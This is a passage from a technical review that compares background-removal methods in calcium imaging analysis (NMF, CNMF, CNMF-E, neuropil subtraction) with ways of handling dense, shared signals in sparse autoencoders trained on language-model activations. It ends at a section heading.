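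Bleaching is slow, so subtracting a gradual trend from each pixel removes most of it. The rest of the background comes from out-of-focus cells and neuropil, which contain the same indicator as the neurons of interest, so their light rises and decays at the same speed. Filtering over time to suppress this light would suppress the neurons' signals as well.

### How background leaks into a neuron

Suppose that a movie contains one neuron, with footprint a and activity c, and one background source, with pattern b across the pixels and activity f over time. For any number ε,

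b fᵀ + a cᵀ = b (f − εc)ᵀ + (a + εb) cᵀ

b fᵀ + a cᵀ = (b − εa) fᵀ + a (c + εf)ᵀ

When the right-hand sides are multiplied out, the terms with ε cancel. In the first line, some of the background's pattern has leaked into the neuron's footprint. In the second, some of the background's activity has leaked into the neuron's activity. Here is an example with four pixels in a row, three frames and ε = 1:

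| Account | Background pattern | Background activity | Footprint | Neuron's activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 5, 3 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Leak into the footprint | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 3, 2 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Leak into the activity | 2, 1, 1, 2 | 4, 5, 3 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 4, 7, 4 |

All three accounts give 8, 10 and 6 in the outer pixels and 8, 12 and 7 in the inner ones. Nonnegativity would exclude the first leak only if f − εc fell below zero in some frame, and the second only if b − εa fell below zero in some pixel. If the background is positive in every frame and pixel, both differences stay nonnegative for a small enough ε, so NMF has a range of equally good solutions, and a stronger background widens that range by allowing a larger ε.

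Each leak needs a different constraint. Requiring small footprints rules out the first leak, because a + εb covers the whole image, but not the second, which leaves the footprint unchanged. Requiring sparse activity rules out the second leak, because the true neuron is silent in the first frame while c + εf is never zero. Requiring a smooth background also rules out the second leak, because b − εa has a dent in the shape of the cell. Neither of these last two constraints stops the first leak, which changes neither c nor b.

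A negative ε describes leaks from the neuron into the background. Nonnegativity usually prevents these because they would make the footprint negative outside the cell, or the activity negative whenever the cell was silent. The exception is a cell with a steady glow. That light could belong to either the neuron or the background term, so the data alone do not determine a neuron's baseline.

### Spurious correlations

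Leaks into the activity are especially harmful when researchers want to know which neurons act together. Suppose that the background contributes a variance of 90 to each of two cells, and each cell's own signal a variance of 10. The two cells and the background are all independent. If an imperfect correction leaves 30% of the background's amplitude in both traces, the leftover has a variance of 0.3² × 90 = 8.1. The traces share all of it, so their correlation is

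8.1 / (8.1 + 10) ≈ 0.45

even though the neurons have nothing to do with each other. Other errors give:

| Share of the background's amplitude left in | Leftover variance | Correlation between the two traces |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 22.5 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 8.1 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| −30% (too much subtracted) | 8.1 | 0.45 |

The correction has to remove more than 92% of the background's amplitude to keep the false correlation below 0.05. A longer recording does not help, because it only makes the estimate of the false correlation more precise.

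The last row shows that subtracting too much is just as harmful. Both traces then contain the same inverted copy of the background, which also makes them rise and fall together. The analyst therefore can't tell from the correlation between two cells whether too much or too little was subtracted. At least in this example, the analyst can tell from each trace's correlation with the background, which is positive after too little subtraction and negative after too much.

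### CNMF: one pattern for the whole background

*A structured matrix factorization framework for large scale calcium imaging data analysis* introduced constrained nonnegative matrix factorization (CNMF), which models the background as the single fixed pattern described in the first section, written as the rank-1 matrix b fᵀ.

CNMF alternates between two problems. With the activities fixed, it looks for the footprints with the smallest total brightness. With the footprints fixed, it looks for the activities with the fewest spikes in total. In both cases the result has to explain each pixel i to within its noise:

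‖Yᵢ − AᵢC − bᵢfᵀ‖ ≤ σᵢ√T

where Yᵢ and Aᵢ are the rows of Y and A for that pixel, σᵢ is the standard deviation of its noise and T is the number of frames.

The method estimates the noise from the movie, so the analyst does not have to choose how heavily to penalize brightness and spikes. Noise differs from frame to frame, so it adds to a pixel's variance but not to the covariance between one frame and the next. If V₀ is the variance and V₁ and V₂ are the covariances at a distance of one and two frames, then for calcium that keeps a fraction γ of its level from one frame to the next

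γ = V₂ / V₁ and σ² = V₀ − V₁ / γ

With values of 10, 7.2 and 6.48, for example, γ is 0.9 and the noise has a variance of 2.

CNMF puts no penalty on b or f, so when light could belong to either a neuron or the background, it assigns the light to the background. This works against both leaks, because a + εb has more total brightness than a, and c + εf requires more spikes than c. The algorithm also moves stray pixels from the footprints into the background. It then does the same with any component whose activity is strongly correlated with the background's. This second step could remove a real neuron that fires at the same time as the cells around it.

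A rank-1 background is adequate for small regions imaged with a two-photon microscope, and analysts can divide larger images into patches and fit a background to each. A rank-1 background fails for miniature microscopes, where several blurs that vary differently over time overlap even in a small area.

Giving the background more patterns does not solve this problem. Zhou and colleagues simulated a movie with 50 neurons and 23 local background sources, then estimated the background by NMF with different numbers of patterns, using ten random starts for each number. More patterns usually improved the estimate, but its quality varied a lot between starts. With enough patterns, the estimated background began to include neurons, since NMF does not prevent a background pattern from taking the shape of a cell.

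### CNMF-E: predicting the background from a ring

Zhou and colleagues' own method, CNMF-E (the E stands for microendoscopic data), does not limit the number of background sources. It assumes instead that each of them is much wider than a cell. The background consists of a constant baseline for each pixel and a fluctuating part F, which satisfies

F(i, t) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ F(j, t)

where j runs over the pixels on a thin ring around pixel i. By default, the method takes a cell body to be 30 micrometres across and gives the ring a radius of 60. The ring is then far enough away not to touch the cell at its centre, but close enough to lie within the same blurs.

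Suppose a pixel lies between two blurs and receives light from each. Pixels on the left of the ring mostly follow the first blur and pixels on the right mostly follow the second, so a weighted sum of the two sides reproduces the background at the centre. The flashes of a cell at the centre never reach the ring, so the sum cannot reproduce them and they remain for the neurons' term. In the simulation, the ring had a radius of 15 pixels and contained nearly 100 pixels, enough to represent many sources at once.

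Because each pixel has its own weights, the ring restricts the timing of the background more than its brightness. It can fit a background with a cell-shaped dent, as in the second leak, by using smaller weights inside the cell. The ring alone therefore does not exclude that leak, and CNMF-E still depends on sparse spikes to exclude it.

Its model of calcium is slightly richer than a constant decay. The level in each frame usually depends on the two frames before it:

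c(t) = γ₁c(t − 1) + γ₂c(t − 2) + s(t), with s(t) ≥ 0

With γ₁ = 1.4 and γ₂ = −0.45, a single spike produces the levels 1, 1.4, 1.51, 1.48 and 1.40, a quick rise followed by a slow decay. The rule also helps keep out some of the background. If the whole image suddenly dims, the model cannot assign the change to a neuron, because the level would have to fall faster than calcium can decay. But light from an out-of-focus cell follows the same rule as a real signal, and only the bias toward few spikes makes the model less likely to include it.

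#### The three alternating problems

CNMF-E minimizes the squared difference between the movie and the model by solving three smaller problems in turn:

1. **Footprints.** With the activities and the background fixed, find nonnegative footprints. Each can extend only slightly beyond its previous outline.
2. **Activities.** With the footprints and the background fixed, estimate one neuron's trace at a time and fit the calcium model to it.
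3. **Background.** Subtract the estimated neurons and each pixel's average from the movie. For each pixel, find the ring weights that best predict what is left, by ordinary linear regression.

Each problem is manageable, but the combined problem can have many local solutions, so the result depends on the starting point. Neurons that the algorithm has missed can also distort the regression in the third step, because their flashes are still in the data. To limit this, if a value exceeds the previous background estimate by more than ten standard deviations of the noise, the algorithm replaces it with that estimate.

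To make its initial estimates, the algorithm first passes each frame through a filter shaped like a cell. The filter's weights sum to zero, so an evenly lit area gives zero while a cell-sized spot gives a peak. The algorithm then looks for pixels whose filtered trace peaks at ten or more times the noise and has a correlation of at least 0.8 with the neighbouring pixels. It estimates one neuron from the best candidate, subtracts that neuron from the movie and repeats the search. The first estimate of the neuron's activity comes from the filtered movie, but its footprint has to come from the raw movie because the filter distorts the shapes of cells. The filter also produces negative values around each cell, so plain NMF cannot be run directly on the filtered movie.

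Between rounds, the analyst or the program can merge components that belong to one cell, delete false ones and search the residual for missed cells. PCA/ICA has no comparable way to improve its other components after someone rejects a bad one.

#### Results on simulated movies

Zhou and colleagues compared three methods on a simulated movie of 2,000 frames, with 200 neurons that overlapped strongly:

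| | PCA/ICA | CNMF | CNMF-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Data only | True footprints and activities | Data only |
| Neurons found | 195 | Given in advance | 200 |
| Correlations between neurons | Near zero | Slightly too high | Close to the truth |

CNMF did worse than CNMF-E even though it started from the correct answer and used a background rank of seven, the best of the 16 tried. Leftover background contaminated its traces. A better starting point cannot explain the difference, so this is good evidence that the background model accounts for much of it.

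PCA/ICA missed only five neurons, but its traces were much less accurate. The correlations between them were close to zero, as is usual with ICA. Setting everything below three standard deviations to zero restored some correlation, but not the correct pattern. When two neighbouring cells had a true correlation of 0.9, PCA/ICA could often still separate them, but it added downward spikes to their traces that no calcium signal would contain. CNMF-E separated the pair at a correlation of 0.95. It also found all the neurons over a wide range of noise levels, while PCA/ICA missed most of them as the noise increased.

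The 200-neuron simulation favours CNMF-E in one respect. Zhou and colleagues took its background from a real recording to make it realistic, but they extracted it with CNMF-E, so it suits the ring model well. The 50-neuron movie was a fairer test. Its background included smooth blobs five times as wide as the cells and a simulated blood vessel about as narrow as a cell. CNMF-E estimated this background more accurately than NMF did with any number of patterns they tried. But the score was an average over all pixels, so it does not show how accurate the estimate was near the vessel.

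#### Results on real recordings

In the striatum recording, CNMF-E returned 692 components and PCA/ICA returned 547, after the same automatic screening for false positives. These counts depend heavily on how the components are screened. An earlier preprint of *Efficient and accurate extraction of in vivo calcium signals* reported 550 and 384, with false PCA/ICA components removed by hand. Most of the additional CNMF-E components had weak signals. Many had the shape of a cell and clear calcium events, but no independent record showed which neurons were present, so a larger count does not by itself mean a better result. In a hippocampus recording with far fewer active cells, each method returned 24 components, 20 of which matched.

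Trace quality is a more useful comparison. Where both methods found the same neuron, the CNMF-E trace was usually cleaner, even before the calcium model had smoothed it. ICA's footprints were often too small and had negative edges, because the method reduces the overlap between neighbours to make them more independent. In another experiment, mice received 11 unpredictable foot shocks. For 12 neurons that both methods found, the CNMF-E traces showed responses that stood out more clearly from the variation between trials.

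### Subtracting the neuropil

Two-photon microscopes produce a weaker background, and many laboratories remove it with a much simpler formula:

corrected trace = cell's trace − r × surrounding trace

The surrounding trace is the average brightness near the cell, usually in a ring, and r is a fixed coefficient. This method resembles the ring model, except that the analyst gives every pixel the same weight and chooses the total weight in advance.

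The right value of r is hard to determine from a movie alone. In *Relationship between simultaneously recorded spiking activity and fluorescence signal*, Huang, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021) filmed neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetised mice while recording individual neurons with an electrode, which gave the true time of every spike. Of 213 neurons, 48 passed the quality checks. For each value of r, the researchers measured how well the corrected trace separated moments with a single spike from moments with none.

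Subtracting too little leaves neuropil activity that looks like activity in the cell and causes false positives, while subtracting too much cancels real events and causes misses. In some cells, a large r made the baseline negative. Researchers usually divide the change in signal by the baseline, so the negative baseline inverted the whole trace.

For 20 neurons with the fast indicator GCaMP6f, the best coefficient r averaged 0.82, with a standard error of 0.07. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 between cells, so the average will be far from the best value for many of them. For many neurons with the slower and more sensitive GCaMP6s, the choice of r made little difference.

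Huang and colleagues describe the overall effect on detection as modest, but note that it may be greater when the whole network is active together, for example during strong sensory stimulation. The effect on correlations could also be larger than the effect on detection, because leftover background that is too small to be mistaken for a spike may still make two traces rise and fall together.

Laboratories have not agreed on how much of the surrounding trace to subtract. Two studies from 2026 both processed their recordings with Suite2p, but *Continuous flash suppression responses in mouse visual cortex* subtracted 0.7 times the surrounding trace and *A critical initialization for biological neural networks* subtracted all of it. If the surrounding trace contributed 0.82 of its amplitude to a cell's trace, subtracting 0.7 would leave 15% of that contribution in place, and subtracting all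 of it would remove 22% too much.

*The influence of cortical activity on perception depends on behavioral state* (2024) estimated a separate coefficient for each cell, chosen so that the cell's baseline no longer correlated with the neuropil. This allows for differences in labelling and focus, but assumes that a cell's baseline is unrelated to the activity around it. If a neuron's slow fluctuations follow its neighbours', the correction removes part of the neuron's own signal.

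Simple subtraction can be good enough when researchers average over many repetitions. Glas and colleagues filmed the same 488 neurons with a miniature microscope and a two-photon microscope while anaesthetised mice were shown moving stripes. For the miniature microscope, they subtracted the full brightness of a 27-micrometre ring. The cells' preferred orientations and the sharpness of their tuning agreed closely between the two microscopes. But they had labelled only about a third of the excitatory cells in the area to reduce out-of-focus light, and the agreement may be worse in densely labelled tissue.

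### Removing components after extraction

Another option is to extract the traces first, then run ICA on them and delete the components that look like artefacts. Adedayo (2026), in *Blind Source Separation Can Distort Behavior and Connectivity Analyses of Calcium Transients*, tested this on simulated neurons with known connections. Adedayo added artefacts to the traces and used several algorithms to infer which neurons influenced which others. F1 scores the inferred connections from 0 to 1, combining the share of reported connections that are real with the share of real connections that are reported.

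| Inference method | Clean traces | Traces with artefacts | After deleting components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granger causality (c-GC) | 0.750 | 0.585 | 0 |
| A variant of it (c-GC*) | 0.714 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Conditional independence tests (PCMCI+ and JPCMCI+) | 0.857 | 0.658 | 0 |

The figures are medians over eight scenarios, each simulated 30 times, for four separation methods. After cleaning, the algorithms usually found no connections. Picking the best setting for each scenario raised the median only to 0.077 for one group of methods and left it at 0 for the others. Cleaning also made the traces less like the true ones, lowering the median correlation from 0.83 to 0.60. The deleted components evidently contained much of the neurons' own activity.

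In recordings from zebrafish larvae, the same kind of cleaning instead made the inferred networks much denser. No one knows the true connections in those fish, so the denser networks are not necessarily wrong, but an analyst could not have predicted the direction of the change. Cleaning sometimes made it easier to predict a fish's tail movements from its neural activity, although Adedayo found that a simple low-pass filter or PCA often did as well or better.

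CNMF-E avoids part of this problem because it works on the movie, where a cell and the background blur have different shapes. Reducing each cell to a single trace discards that spatial information, so a method that works on traces has to identify the background by its timing, which is similar to the cell's.

### Current pipelines

The ring model is still widely used for miniature microscopes. Most recent changes add steps before or after it, often to handle signals it does not describe well.

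A narrow blood vessel, for example, covers only a few of the ring's pixels, so its fluctuations are harder to predict than those of a wide blur. *A sensitive soma-localized red fluorescent calcium indicator for in vivo imaging* (2025) used the ring model but excluded cells in or near vessels. *Mesoscale Recovery of Microglial and Neuronal Dynamics After Craniotomy Across Wide Cortex* (2026) did the same, using an automatic map of the vessels. It then passed the remaining traces through a neural network trained on manually inspected examples to reject signals caused by movement or blood flow.

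In long experiments, the baseline brightness changes between sessions, so joining the movies end to end creates sudden jumps that can look like signals. *A comprehensive suite for extracting neuron signals across multiple sessions* (Vergara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes CaliAli, a version of CNMF-E for such recordings. CaliAli first removes the slow trend from each pixel and rescales the pixel's noise, with an optional extra background subtraction for difficult movies. It then processes the sessions in batches and averages the ring weights over them.

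Earlier batch methods passed the components from each batch on to the next and searched the residual for new neurons. They could then count pieces of dendrite left in the residual as neurons, and these false neurons could accumulate. In a simulation with 40 sessions, CaliAli performed about as well as CNMF run on the whole movie at once, while using no more memory than the earlier batch method. Averaging the weights assumes that the background spreads across the image in much the same way in every session, which may not hold if the focal plane shifts.

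Some pipelines remove most of the background before identifying neurons. Minian, which *CalTrig* (2025) used for its recordings, subtracts scattered light during preprocessing and then updates the footprints and activities as CNMF does. A commercial CNMF-E pipeline in *Major Depressive Disorder associated dysregulation of ZBTB7A in orbitofrontal cortex* (2025) first applied a spatial filter and subtracted the average brightness of each frame. Removing the background first is simpler and often needs less memory, but any mistake carries over to every later step. CNMF-E can correct its background estimate as its estimates of the neurons improve.

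Even a good background model needs enough signal. *Simultaneous single-cell calcium imaging of neuronal population activity and brain-wide BOLD fMRI* (2026) used CNMF-E on calcium recordings made inside an MRI scanner and obtained 236 neurons from five animals, but excluded four other animals because it extracted too few cells from them.

A newer approach trains a neural network to reconstruct the image without the scattered light. Howe, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Light-field deep learning enables high-throughput, scattering-mitigated calcium imaging*, trained a network on slices of mouse brain, using two-photon images of the same tissue as a guide. The network then reconstructed the positions of cells from images taken by a one-photon microscope that captures a whole volume in each frame. For two cells that overlapped and touched in depth, the traces had a correlation of 0.60 with a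 conventional reconstruction and 0.41 with the network.

That pair was a worst case. Over 39 pairs of nearby neurons, the median correlation fell only from 0.21 to 0.18. Using the same network to locate the cells but separating their signals by matrix inversion gave 0.30. Howe and colleagues acknowledge that real connections between neurons also contribute to these correlations. Since they compared the same cells in the same recordings, the differences between methods must come from the processing, but the true correlation could be higher or lower than any of these values.

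## Removing a shared background from network activations

Someone analyzing calcium imaging data can model the background with its own term. An SAE has only the decoder bias b₂, which is the same at every token, but much of the shared signal in a transformer varies from token to token.

### Five kinds of background

| Background | Usual treatment | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Mean vector | Subtract it, or let the decoder bias learn it | Variation along the same direction |
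| First-token outliers and a few huge coordinates | Drop the first token, or rescale each vector | Outliers at other tokens, and no account of the dropped ones |
| Leading principal components | Whiten the activations | The same signal at a smaller size |
| Position in the text | Usually nothing | Latents that track position |
| Slowly changing context | Usually nothing | Latents that stay active over long passages |

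The mean vector makes activations from unrelated texts similar. If every activation is the sum of one common vector of length 3 and some independent variation of length 1, any two activations have a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Subtracting the mean removes this similarity, but not any variation along the same direction. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found a group of frequently active latents whose directions lie close to the decoder bias or its opposite, so the strength of the common signal seems to vary between tokens.

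A few tokens, especially the first in a text, can have vectors many times longer than the rest, usually because a few coordinates are very large. If the first token of every 1,024-token text has a vector 100 times as long as the others, it contributes about 91% of the total squared length, so an SAE that minimizes squared error would mostly learn to reconstruct one token in a thousand. Dividing the whole data set by a constant does not help, because the ratio stays the same. Many researchers drop the first token, but then their SAEs don't describe it reliably. The network uses that token, since many attention heads put most of their attention on it when they have nothing to copy from elsewhere, a pattern called an attention sink. Rescaling every vector to the same length, as Liu and Han did for ICA, keeps the token but makes the features' activities somewhat dependent on one another.

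The leading principal components are the directions in which the activations vary most. They can contain any of the other backgrounds and also strong features.

Position matters at every token, since predicting the full stop depends on how far into the sentence the token is. An analyst could estimate part of this positional signal by averaging the activations at each position over many texts, because the content would average out. The average would capture the distance from the start of the text but not from the start of the sentence, because sentences start at different positions in each text.

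Slowly changing context includes the topic, the style and the speaker. Whether it counts as background depends on the research question. A researcher looking for features of single words may want to remove it, but it is the signal of interest for someone studying how a model follows a conversation.

### A leak at no cost in sparsity

In the previous section, background leaked into a neuron's footprint because adding εb to the footprint a and subtracting εc from the background's activity f left the recording unchanged. The decoder bias prevents this leak because its activity is fixed at 1 for every token. It cannot fall to offset the extra εb when the latent is active, so the extra εb would add reconstruction error. Subtracting εa from the bias and adding ε to the latent's activity at every token would leak background into that activity instead. The latent would then be active at every token,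 which the sparsity rule discourages.

A dense latent, meaning one that is active at a large share of tokens, offers no such protection. Suppose that one represents a varying background with direction b, and that a sparse latent represents a feature with direction a. Both directions have length one and are at right angles. Here are two accounts of the same three tokens, with ε = 1:

| | True account | After the leak |
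|---|---|---|
| Direction of the sparse latent | a | (a + b)/√2 |
| Activity of the sparse latent | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 2.83, 0 |
| Activity of the dense latent | 5, 4, 6 | 5, 2, 6 |
| Active latents (L0) | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 1 |
| Sum of all activities | 17 | 15.8 |

Both accounts rebuild the activations exactly and use the same number of latents, so a TopK SAE's training objective does not favour the true one. An L1 penalty favours the leak. A negative ε also leaves L0 unchanged, so the number of active latents does not determine whether the sparse latent's direction tilts towards the background or away from it.

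In calcium movies, leftover background creates false correlations between traces. In this example, the sparse latent is still active at the right tokens, but its direction is distorted. If two latents have perpendicular true directions and each absorbs background with ε = 0.5, their learned directions have a cosine similarity of 0.2. With ε = 1 the similarity is 0.5, and a researcher could easily mistake the two for related concepts. Adding either direction to the activations to steer the model would also add background. The dense latent's activity is distorted too, since it dips whenever one of the sparse latents is active.

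This calculation shows that the leak does not raise the loss, but it does not show that training produces the leak. The overlap penalty in iSAE would discourage it, because that penalty applies to latents that are active together. But if a feature's true direction overlaps with the background, the same penalty would push the estimate away from that direction.

### Are dense latents a fault of the method?

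Since SAE latents are meant to activate sparsely, some researchers have treated dense latents as a defect and added penalties to remove them. Sun and colleagues asked whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the activations. They counted a latent as dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens, and mostly studied the public Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

In their main test, they removed from the activations every direction spanned by the dense latents of an SAE at layer 25, near the end of the network. They then trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of latents that were not dense. If training produced dense latents whatever the data, new ones should have appeared in both cases. Far fewer appeared when they removed the dense directions than in the control, both in SAEs with about 16,000 latents and in SAEs with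 about 33,000. Training the original SAEs for longer did not reduce their number of dense latents.

The test locates a dense signal in particular directions of the residual stream, but it does not show that each dense latent corresponds to one feature. Many sparse features that share a direction could add up to a signal that is nearly always present, and removing the direction would remove that signal too. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are such mixtures. They also note that latents that are almost always active together can exchange parts of their directions without affecting the reconstruction, so the SAE may find the right subspace but the wrong axes within it.

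#### Opposed pairs

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues scored each latent by comparing it with every other one, multiplying the cosine similarity of their encoder weights by that of their decoder directions, and keeping the highest product. In these SAEs, scores near 1 came only from opposite pairs, with both similarities near −1, although two copies of the same latent would also score near 1. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 Small and in TopK SAEs.

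An SAE with one-sided latents represents a single signed axis with such a pair. With only one dense latent, the leak must not make its activity negative. A pair removes this limit because the opposite latent takes over when the activity crosses zero, so one of the two is active on either side.

#### What they track

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents with automatic tests. These are the main kinds:

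| Kind | What it tracks | Where it is most common |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Sentence and paragraph before layer 10, text throughout |
| Meaningful word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Early layers |
| Context-binding | The current topic or entity, which differs from text to text | Middle layers |
| Alphabet | Possible next tokens that begin with a certain letter | Final layer |
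| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Last layers |

One opposed pair of dense latents usually reconstructs most of the first principal component. The other dense latents don't simply follow the leading components, so removing those components would not precisely remove the dense signal.

Context-binding latents are hard to label in the usual way. One opposed pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and used a second language model to judge which side of the pair the continuation resembled. For the eleven pairs that steered best, the comparison was inconclusive in 2–5% of cases with examples from the same text, and in 53–80% of cases with examples from other texts. Each direction may work like a register that holds whatever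 the passage is about. If so, a label that summarizes its strongest examples across many texts would be vague or wrong. But the experiment can't rule out that the direction has one abstract meaning that people find hard to name.

#### The effect on the model's confidence

The clearest evidence that the network uses some of its dense signal comes from the nullspace latents. The last step of a language model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix to score each possible next token. Some directions of the residual stream barely affect these scores. At layer 25, only 0.4% of latents lie substantially in the ten weakest of these directions, but three quarters of those latents are dense, and these dense ones make up 40% of the layer's dense latents.

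Such a direction can still affect the prediction, because the model divides the residual stream by its overall size before computing the scores. Suppose the part used to compute the scores has length 3 and the rest, at right angles to it, has length 4. The total length is 5, so after the division the useful part is only 60% of the size it would have had alone. The scores move closer together, and the model becomes less certain of the next token.

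Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing the signal along each latent's direction with a constant and measuring the change in the entropy of the prediction, which is high when the model is uncertain. Some nullspace latents had a much larger effect than 50 randomly chosen latents. Removing the direction of one opposed pair lowered the entropy, as the calculation predicts, and the effect shrank substantially when they kept the divisor at its original value. Subtracting this signal as background would therefore have discarded a mechanism that adjusts the model's confidence.

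Some nullspace latents had no such effect, and Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents overall. Their results suggest that much of the dense signal is real and that the network uses at least some of it, but they do not justify treating every dense latent as a feature.

### Whitening

Whitening is standard before ICA and was part of classical sparse coding, but most SAEs work on unwhitened activations. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B with and without whitening. When they use whitening, the SAE encodes and reconstructs the whitened vectors, and they reverse the whitening before measuring the error. The error still gives the most weight to the directions with the most variance, while the encoder and the sparsity penalty work in a space where all directions have equal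 variance.

| Average score | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Sparse probing with one latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted deletion | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

The last three rows are SAEBench tests. Targeted deletion measures whether deleting a class's latents harms mainly that class. Sparse probing improved clearly for both designs, which is the most convincing result. On the other two tests, only the ReLU SAEs improved significantly. Their targeted deletion score rose by 372%, but from a very low level, and remained below that of an ordinary TopK SAE. On these two tests, whitening seems to fix a weakness of ReLU SAEs that TopK SAEs don't have.

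The L1 penalty is one possible reason. A strong background needs large activities, and the penalty grows with their size. Whitening makes them smaller, which reduces the penalty. TopK limits the number of active latents regardless of their size, so whitening would help it less. Sarawatula and Klindt instead propose that keeping a fixed number of active latents discards weak but informative ones, which limits how much whitening can help.

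Reconstruction became slightly worse in both designs. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening gives noisy directions the same weight as informative ones, so the SAE may use latents to represent noise. In a two-dimensional simulation, they also found that the sparsest dictionary matched the true directions better after whitening. That simulation had as many channels as sources, and whitening doesn't reduce the problem to a rotation, as it did there, when there are more sources than channels.

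Whitening does not separate the background from the features. A background that fluctuates at every token still does so after whitening, but with a smaller amplitude. The leak also remains possible, because multiplying both accounts by the same whitening matrix leaves them equal, and each keeps the same active latents.

### Nothing takes the place of the ring

The ring of pixels in CNMF-E has to be close enough to its centre to share the background there, but far enough away to miss the cell. Both conditions depend on distance, and the coordinates of a residual stream have no spatial arrangement. Coordinate 17 is no closer to coordinate 18 than to coordinate 700, and a feature's direction can involve any of them. A prediction of one coordinate from the others would therefore include the features along with the background.

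Tokens and layers do have an order, so researchers can predict an activation from earlier tokens or from an earlier layer instead:

| Predict from | What counts as background | Features that disappear with it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier tokens | Whatever persists through the text | Topics and other long-lasting features |
| An earlier layer | Whatever the network carries forward | Features that the earlier layer already contained |

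A feature that first appears at the current token is like a cell at the centre of the ring, since earlier tokens contain no direct trace of it. A feature that has been active for the past hundred tokens is like a cell wide enough to reach the ring. Calcium analysts can rule out such cells because they know how large a cell body is, but interpretability researchers have no comparable limit on how long a feature can stay active.

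### Predicting from earlier tokens

An SAE's sparsity rule is based on the assumptions that tokens are independent and that about the same number of latents are active early and late in a text. Lubana and colleagues found that the growth in dimensions over a text nearly disappeared when they shuffled the tokens.

Lubana and colleagues obtained their figure of up to 80% of the variance by finding the linear combination of the 500 preceding tokens' vectors that came closest to the current vector. This figure needs a baseline because 500 random directions would also explain some of the variance, on average about 22% in Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 channels, and about 12% in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096. They plot baselines for random directions and for the first token alongside their results.

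The context does much better than random directions, but those are an easy baseline. Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so 500 vectors from an unrelated text would probably also do better than random ones. The best combination also depends on the current vector, so the 80% measures how well the context can express that vector rather than predict it. When Lubana and colleagues trained a model to rebuild activations from the context alone, it explained only 29–40% of the variance.

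In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) tested whether the latents active a few tokens earlier in ordinary SAEs could reduce the error at the current token. Earlier latents from the same document did reduce it, but by less as the distance grew. As a control, they used latents from shuffled documents, made up of sentences from different texts, and these did not reduce the error. The context therefore contains information about the current token that an SAE misses, and the gain does not come merely from extra parameters.

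#### Temporal Feature Analysis

Lubana and colleagues proposed a method called Temporal Feature Analysis, which models each activation as

x(t) = D z_pred(t) + D z_new(t)

Here z_pred contains the activities that the context can predict, and z_new contains those that are new at token t. The method computes them in three steps:

1. A ReLU layer turns the current vector and each earlier one into a list of nonnegative activities.
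2. An attention layer compares the current vector with the earlier ones, and takes a weighted average of the earlier activities. This gives z_pred.
3. The method subtracts D z_pred from x and passes the rest to a TopK or BatchTopK encoder, which gives z_new. (BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents in a batch of tokens instead of the number at each one.)

Only z_new has to be sparse, so the method has a separate background term like the one in CNMF-E and assumes independence between tokens only for the new part.

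Temporal Feature Analysis reconstructed activations about as well as standard SAEs. On web text, for example, it and a BatchTopK SAE both explained 79% of the variance. The predictable part accounted for 74–81% of the reconstruction's length but explained only 11–17% of the variance by itself, while the new part explained 64–66%. This fits a background, which we would expect to be large but vary little. Some of the predictable part may just be the mean vector, since the equation has no constant term and a constant is perfectly predictable.

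The predictable part draws on about 2,000 dictionary entries, but Lubana and colleagues found that the activities of these entries effectively vary in only 20 to 30 dimensions, compared with 390 to 410 for the new part. The predictable part is therefore similar to a calcium background with a few dozen patterns.

To test whether the split separates slow signals from fast ones, Lubana and colleagues divided the activations for short stories into low and high frequencies and compared each half with the methods' outputs. A similarity of 1 means that two representations relate the tokens to one another in the same way:

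| | Slow half | Fast half |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

This result partly follows from the method, because an average over earlier tokens changes slowly whatever it averages. The same applies to plots in which the predictable part traces a smooth path through a conversation while SAE activities change abruptly. A plain running average of the activations would be a useful comparison.

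Other tests depend less on smoothness. In 50 stories written by GPT-5, the predictable part was more similar for tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events. In another test, the model read a random walk on a 3-by-3 grid of unrelated words and had to infer which words were neighbours. Swapping in another word's predictable part at the last token shifted the model's predictions to that word's neighbours for four of the nine words. For two of those four, editing the new part also worked. This is modest evidence that the network uses the predictable part.

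The method also has trouble keeping its two parts separate, because the training objective doesn't specify which part should explain a signal that both can represent. Lubana and colleagues report that the parts compete during training, and that the new part sometimes takes over and makes the predictable part useless. This happened often with Llama until they replaced TopK with BatchTopK. At a deeper layer of Llama, the predictable part never became dominant, possibly because late layers discard context that is no longer useful. Luo and colleagues add that the attention layer adds about a billion parameters, and that the method reconstructed activations less accurately than theirs under an equal budget.

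#### Letting each latent decay

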